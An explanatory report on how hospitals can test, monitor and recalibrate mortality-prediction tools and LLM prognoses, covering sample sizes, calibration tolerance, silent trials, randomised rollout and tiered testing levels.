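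Nine hundred patients are enough to expose a large bias. If a tool predicts 270 deaths among them and 360 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.33, with a confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.44. But 900 patients are too few to show that a tool is within 10% of the truth, because the interval would extend slightly past 10% even if observed deaths matched predictions exactly. The hospital needs about 2,700 patients for an 80% chance of showing that a perfectly calibrated tool meets that standard. If the tolerance is 20%, 900 patients give about a 90% chance.

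These figures concern only the average. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. Estimating the observed/expected ratio precisely requires 423 patients, and the calibration slope requires 949. Riley and colleagues consider the usual rules of 100 or 200 events only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the forecasts are spread.

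In 100 simulated validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients, the calibration curves gave estimates of the actual risk from about 60% to 100% where the model predicted 90%. With 949 patients, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. A hospital can run the same simulation before it collects any data to check whether it has enough patients for a useful result.

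### How much error to accept

The tolerance for bias should depend on how the forecast affects the decision. Suppose software sends an alert whenever a forecast reaches 40%, and the forecasts for 1,000 patients are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each percentage point of bias puts ten patients on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the hospital will accept 30 such patients, its tolerance is three points. If clinicians instead see the probability and give it a weight of 0.4 in their own estimates, each point moves four patients across a 40% threshold, so the tolerance can be 7.5 points.

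An error of three percentage points is small at a threshold of 40% but is nearly a third of the risk at a threshold of 10%. A tolerance in percentage points near the threshold is therefore more useful than one ratio for every tool, and Riley and colleagues say that calibration curves should at the very least be precise there. To estimate a 40% death rate to within five points, the hospital needs about 370 patients with forecasts near 40%, or about 1,850 patients in total if one in five has such a forecast. For a margin of three points, it needs more than 5,000 in total, which few hospitals could collect alone.

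### Deaths, not doctors' expectations

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) is the best-documented local audit. It tested Epic's End of Life Care Index and a Stanford model at Stanford, in primary care, inpatient oncology and general hospital medicine. The observed/expected ratios ranged from 1.5 to 4.1, which would make both tools badly optimistic.

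But to avoid waiting for outcomes, the researchers used doctors' expectations in place of observed deaths. They asked doctors whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a set period, and counted every "no" as an event. In hospital medicine, where the period was one year, doctors answered "no" in 99 of 225 cases, and the Stanford model had predicted 65 deaths. If those 99 patients died at the pooled rate of 37% from other studies, about 37 of them would have died within the year, and the model would have been too pessimistic unless at least 29 of the other 126 died as well. In primary care, the doctors' question covered two years, but the index predicted death within one year. The audit may therefore have got even the direction of the error wrong.

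Lu and colleagues also used small samples. They chose sizes that would give a perfectly calibrated tool an interval from 0.74 to 1.34, which required only 66 patients in hospital medicine. An interval that wide can't rule out an error as large as predicting 300 deaths when 400 occur.

The audit is more useful as a guide to how much time such a test takes. It took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. The researchers estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours, because the code and presentations already exist. In the two settings where they had to ask colleagues for answers, that work took 54 to 60 hours. A hospital with complete death records could skip this step.

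Subgroup tests should include patient characteristics that the tool does not use as inputs. In the Dutch test of PREDICT, Wolbink and colleagues found that the overestimate of five-year survival hardly varied with the tumour's oestrogen receptor status (6.3 points against 7.3) or grade (6.3 to 8.9), which are both inputs. It varied far more with the number of other illnesses, which is not an input. An evaluator who had checked only by tumour type would have concluded that the bias was moderate and similar for all patients.

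Some subgroups will be too small for a firm answer. For these, the hospital should report the ratio with its interval rather than an unsigned score, which makes small groups look worse than they are. Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer corrections for unsigned scores. The method that removed the most bias shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, but the corrected score still doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low.

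### Asking an LLM both ways

An LLM needs the same test on past patients, with each question asked in two forms. The hospital asks for the probability that a patient will die within six months and, in a separate query, the probability that the patient will survive. It repeats both queries several times because the same question can get different answers. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a Boston team whose literature-search application gave different results when asked the same question several times in a short period.

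Known outcomes make this much more informative than OptimismBench. Suppose an LLM gives an average of 30% when asked for the risk of death and 60% when asked for the chance of survival. The benchmark's Skew would be 60 − (100 − 30) = −10, which it labels "pessimistic". But if 40% of the patients died, the survival answers were right on average and the death answers were ten points too optimistic. The hospital would then know which wording to use, at least for this model and these patients.

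Cho and Koshiyama ran another check that a hospital could adapt. They added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, such as one saying that a founder had ten years of experience or lacked experience. The forecasts for the two versions differed by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that difference is reasonable, since experience is evidence. A clinical version should add a detail with no bearing on survival, such as that the patient is looking forward to a wedding, and check that the forecast does not change.

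The other check made the evidence steadily stronger or weaker and tested whether the model's probability moved accordingly. In five models, the probability moved the wrong way in 27 to 47% of cases. For a prognosis, the evaluator could worsen the kidney function described in a patient's case in steps and check that the predicted risk of death never falls.

Finally, the LLM should write the message that a clinician or patient would read, and people similar to the intended readers should say what probability they take from it. Half the messages should mention death and half survival, because readers can be too hopeful when told that death is "unlikely" and too gloomy when told that survival is. No hospital standard requires any of these tests, but the automated part is cheap, since testing a hundred patients with two wordings and five repeats takes only 1,000 queries.

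### Three versions of the same forecast

To test what people will do with an error, which calibration tests don't show, researchers can give clinicians simulated cases and randomly show them a forecast that is calibrated, ten points too low or ten points too high. The clinicians estimate the risk and say what they would recommend. A parallel group of patients or volunteers reads the same forecasts, gives their own estimates and chooses a treatment.

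Published experiments have tested only parts of this design. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI, but on diagnosis rather than prognosis. Parikh and colleagues studied prognosis, but centred every forecast on the benchmark. An experiment with both optimistic and pessimistic prognoses would also show whether patients accept good news more readily than bad.

Detecting a shift in clinicians' recommendations takes many more participants than detecting a shift in their estimates. If clinicians give the forecast a weight of 0.4, estimates in the optimistic and pessimistic groups will differ by eight points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 100 answers per version are enough to detect that difference. If the eight-point shift lowers the share who recommend a conversation from 50% to 42%, detecting the change takes about 600 answers per version,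 or 100 clinicians with six cases each. In practice it takes somewhat more, because one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other. The difference between either biased version and the calibrated one is half as large, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many answers.

That is too much for most hospitals but not for a developer or a research network. Hospitals don't each need their own experiment, because the results depend mainly on the display, the users and the decision. Participants, especially patients, should learn afterwards which forecasts were wrong.

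### Forecasts that nobody sees

In silent running, the tool produces forecasts for current patients, but the people treating them don't see the forecasts. The forecasts therefore can't influence the outcomes, and the tool has to work with the kind of data it will receive once deployed.

*The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients.

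A calibration test takes a year at a clinic with 150 eligible patients a month, because the clinic needs six months to reach 900 patients and another six to learn the last outcomes of a six-month forecast. But some faults show up within weeks. If the average forecast was 30% in past patients and is 22% in the first 200 new patients, either the patients are different or an input is missing. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would move that average by only about three points either way.

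Silent trials are fairly common but often measure the wrong things. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 examples published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the AUROC and similar measures, and far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patients. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

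Permission for a silent test is usually easier to get than permission for a trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hospitals in a British test of chest X-ray software could approve the silent phase as a service evaluation because nothing changed for patients. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, but the reviewers must also decide whether the software is a medical device.

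During this phase, hospitals could also ask clinicians to record their own probabilities for some of the same patients. Hospitals would then know whether their clinicians' estimates tend to be too high or too low before the tool influences them, which they can't measure after launch.

### Letting chance decide who starts first

A hospital that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can choose the order at random, as the cancer clinics in Pennsylvania did. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology* lists nine of these clinics, all in one health system. The longer follow-up by Manz and colleagues covered 20,506 patients and 41,021 encounters.

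Changes in decisions are much easier to detect than changes in outcomes. The rise in conversations was large enough that about 115 high-risk encounters per group could have revealed it, ignoring the fact that patients within a clinic tend to be similar. Detecting the much smaller fall in late cancer treatment would require data on about 1,500 deaths per group. A single hospital can therefore learn whether clinicians act on a forecast, but it will seldom have enough patients to tell whether they are better off as a result.

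The hospital can't randomise real patients to a forecast it knows to be wrong, but it can compare clinics with and without the tool. It can also look separately at patients whose forecasts fall near the decision threshold, where a bias would do most harm. Under the Pennsylvania design, every clinic eventually gets the tool, and then no comparison group remains to show whether the forecasts are changing the death rate. Leaving a few clinics without the tool for longer would avoid this.

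HealthDay reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials, and that only three studies measured outcomes such as death or readmission. Large trials are feasible, though. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* is the protocol for one with 166 clinicians and about 5,500 patients whom a mortality algorithm rates as high-risk. It compares prompts to clinicians, prompts to patients, both, and neither. Every prompt depends on the same algorithm, so the trial will not show what effect a biased algorithm would have.

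### When to recalibrate and when to withdraw

A tool that passes every test before deployment can still become biased later. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model that predicted 28-day survival for patients with covid-19 in a New York hospital system. Its AUROC hardly changed, at 0.77 in the first validation and 0.76 in 25,677 later patients, but its average calibration error rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. That measure doesn't show the direction of the error, but survival had risen from 78% to 89%, so the model had almost certainly become too pessimistic.

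Levy and colleagues then tested an automatic repair. After every 500 new patients, the software checked the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded three points. Changing only the intercept reduced the error to 2.1 points, and adjusting the slope as well reduced it to 1.6.

Errors in a model can be fixed only if someone looks for them. At the University of Pennsylvania, a routine check found that during the pandemic the algorithm behind the conversation prompts had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths. Ravi Parikh, who led that study, told KFF Health News that the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, and that many institutions do not routinely monitor their tools. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models.

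If a hospital checks a perfectly calibrated tool on a new group of patients every month and acts whenever the 95% interval excludes 1, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Acting only when the estimate is more than three standard errors from 1 reduces that chance to about 3%, but the hospital will be slower to notice a small bias.

Under a reasonable rule, the hospital would recalibrate the tool when the ratio is outside the tolerance and chance is unlikely to explain it. It would withdraw the probabilities if the error is more than twice the tolerance, or if recalibration fails on the next group of patients. No study has tested this rule. Before recalibrating, the hospital should check whether the forecasts themselves changed the number of deaths. If the tool is a regulated device, the hospital may not be free to adjust it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated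 radiology AI* points out that the changes regulators approve in advance follow the vendor's specifications.

### Hospitals with too few patients

Some US health systems can validate mortality tools in clinical use, as the New York work shows, although Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any could do so for an AI algorithm. Mortality tools are easier to check because the outcome is a date of death, which nobody has to adjudicate as they would a scan. But the examples come from large, well-staffed systems. A review of AI in hospitals, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cites a survey in which only 44% of the US hospitals that used predictive models had checked them for bias, mostly the larger and more profitable ones.

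A hospital with 90 eligible patients and 27 deaths could estimate its observed/expected ratio only to within a range from about 27% below the estimate to 37% above it. Ten such hospitals together have the 900 patients. Riley and colleagues recommend combining records in this way, and a vendor with customers in all ten is well placed to organise it. The combined ratio could hide opposite errors, as averaging the PREDICT results from the Netherlands and Japan would, so each hospital should still check its own ratio for gross errors.

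The first test costs little compared with the tool. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) gives a hypothetical first-year cost of more than $800,000 for a tool that predicts sepsis. Stanford's audit took 115 hours, which comes to $11,500 at an assumed $100 an hour. Permanent monitoring is a greater burden. Nigam Shah, who worked on the Stanford audit, has asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* finds too little evidence to judge whether poorer hospitals in China can afford AI over its lifetime, and suggests that they record staff time, IT support and fees during a pilot.

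A hospital that lacks the resources to check the tool's probabilities can use it only to rank patients for conversations, because an error that affects every patient equally doesn't change the ranking.

### New versions

Developers may replace a model before a year of silent running is over, which is a good reason to make the quick tests easy for the hospital to repeat. Once the hospital has working code and the records of 900 past patients with known outcomes, it can run a new version on those records in days. It can repeat the questions to an LLM just as quickly. It needs to repeat the experiment with clinicians only if the display or the decision changes.

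Updates should be tested too, because a hospital cannot assume that a newer version is better. Wolbink and colleagues cite an earlier validation in which version 2.0 of PREDICT was well calibrated for five-year survival in older women, with 1.07 times as many deaths as predicted. For version 3.1, they found 1.39 times as many. The patients were not the same, so the difference between the versions may be smaller than these ratios imply.

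Stored records reflect past treatment, so a new model can fit them well and still be too pessimistic about current patients. A short silent run and close monitoring in the first months would help catch that. Hospitals that use an LLM also need a contract that keeps the version fixed between tests.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a good tool does harm patients. Based on the Pennsylvania figures, a hospital with 1,000 high-risk encounters a year would have about 100 fewer conversations if it postponed the system for a year, and some of the patients who missed one would die without having told anyone what care they wanted.

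How much patients lose from a delay depends on what the tool does, however. REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED found no clear benefit from showing clinicians a probability alone, so patients probably lose little if a hospital spends a year testing such a display. Where the tool prompts a specific, low-risk action, the hospital can start with a ranked list while it collects outcomes. Introducing the tool to clinics in random order need not add much delay either, if training every clinic would have taken months anyway.

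The amount of testing should therefore follow the stakes. These three levels are proposals:

| Use of the forecast | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list that prompts conversations | Ratios in past patients, compared between groups; four weeks of silent running to check inputs | Yearly check of ratios and of who gets on the list |
| Probability shown to clinicians or patients | Calibration near the threshold; silent running until outcomes are known; wording check for LLMs; evidence from simulated cases | Random order of introduction; quarterly check with preset limits |
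| Forecast that could influence life support or access to a scarce treatment | All of the above, tested on patients who received full treatment; a randomised trial across several hospitals | Continuing comparison group; immediate withdrawal if the tool exceeds its limits |

The lightest level of testing still includes a comparison between groups, because a ranked list can leave out patients whose illnesses the tool ignores. The highest level requires more patients who continued full treatment after a poor prognosis than most hospitals will find, and a trial that no single hospital could run. Until a larger study exists, the safest course is to keep such forecasts out of decisions about life support, even if the tool is good enough to suggest whom to talk to first.
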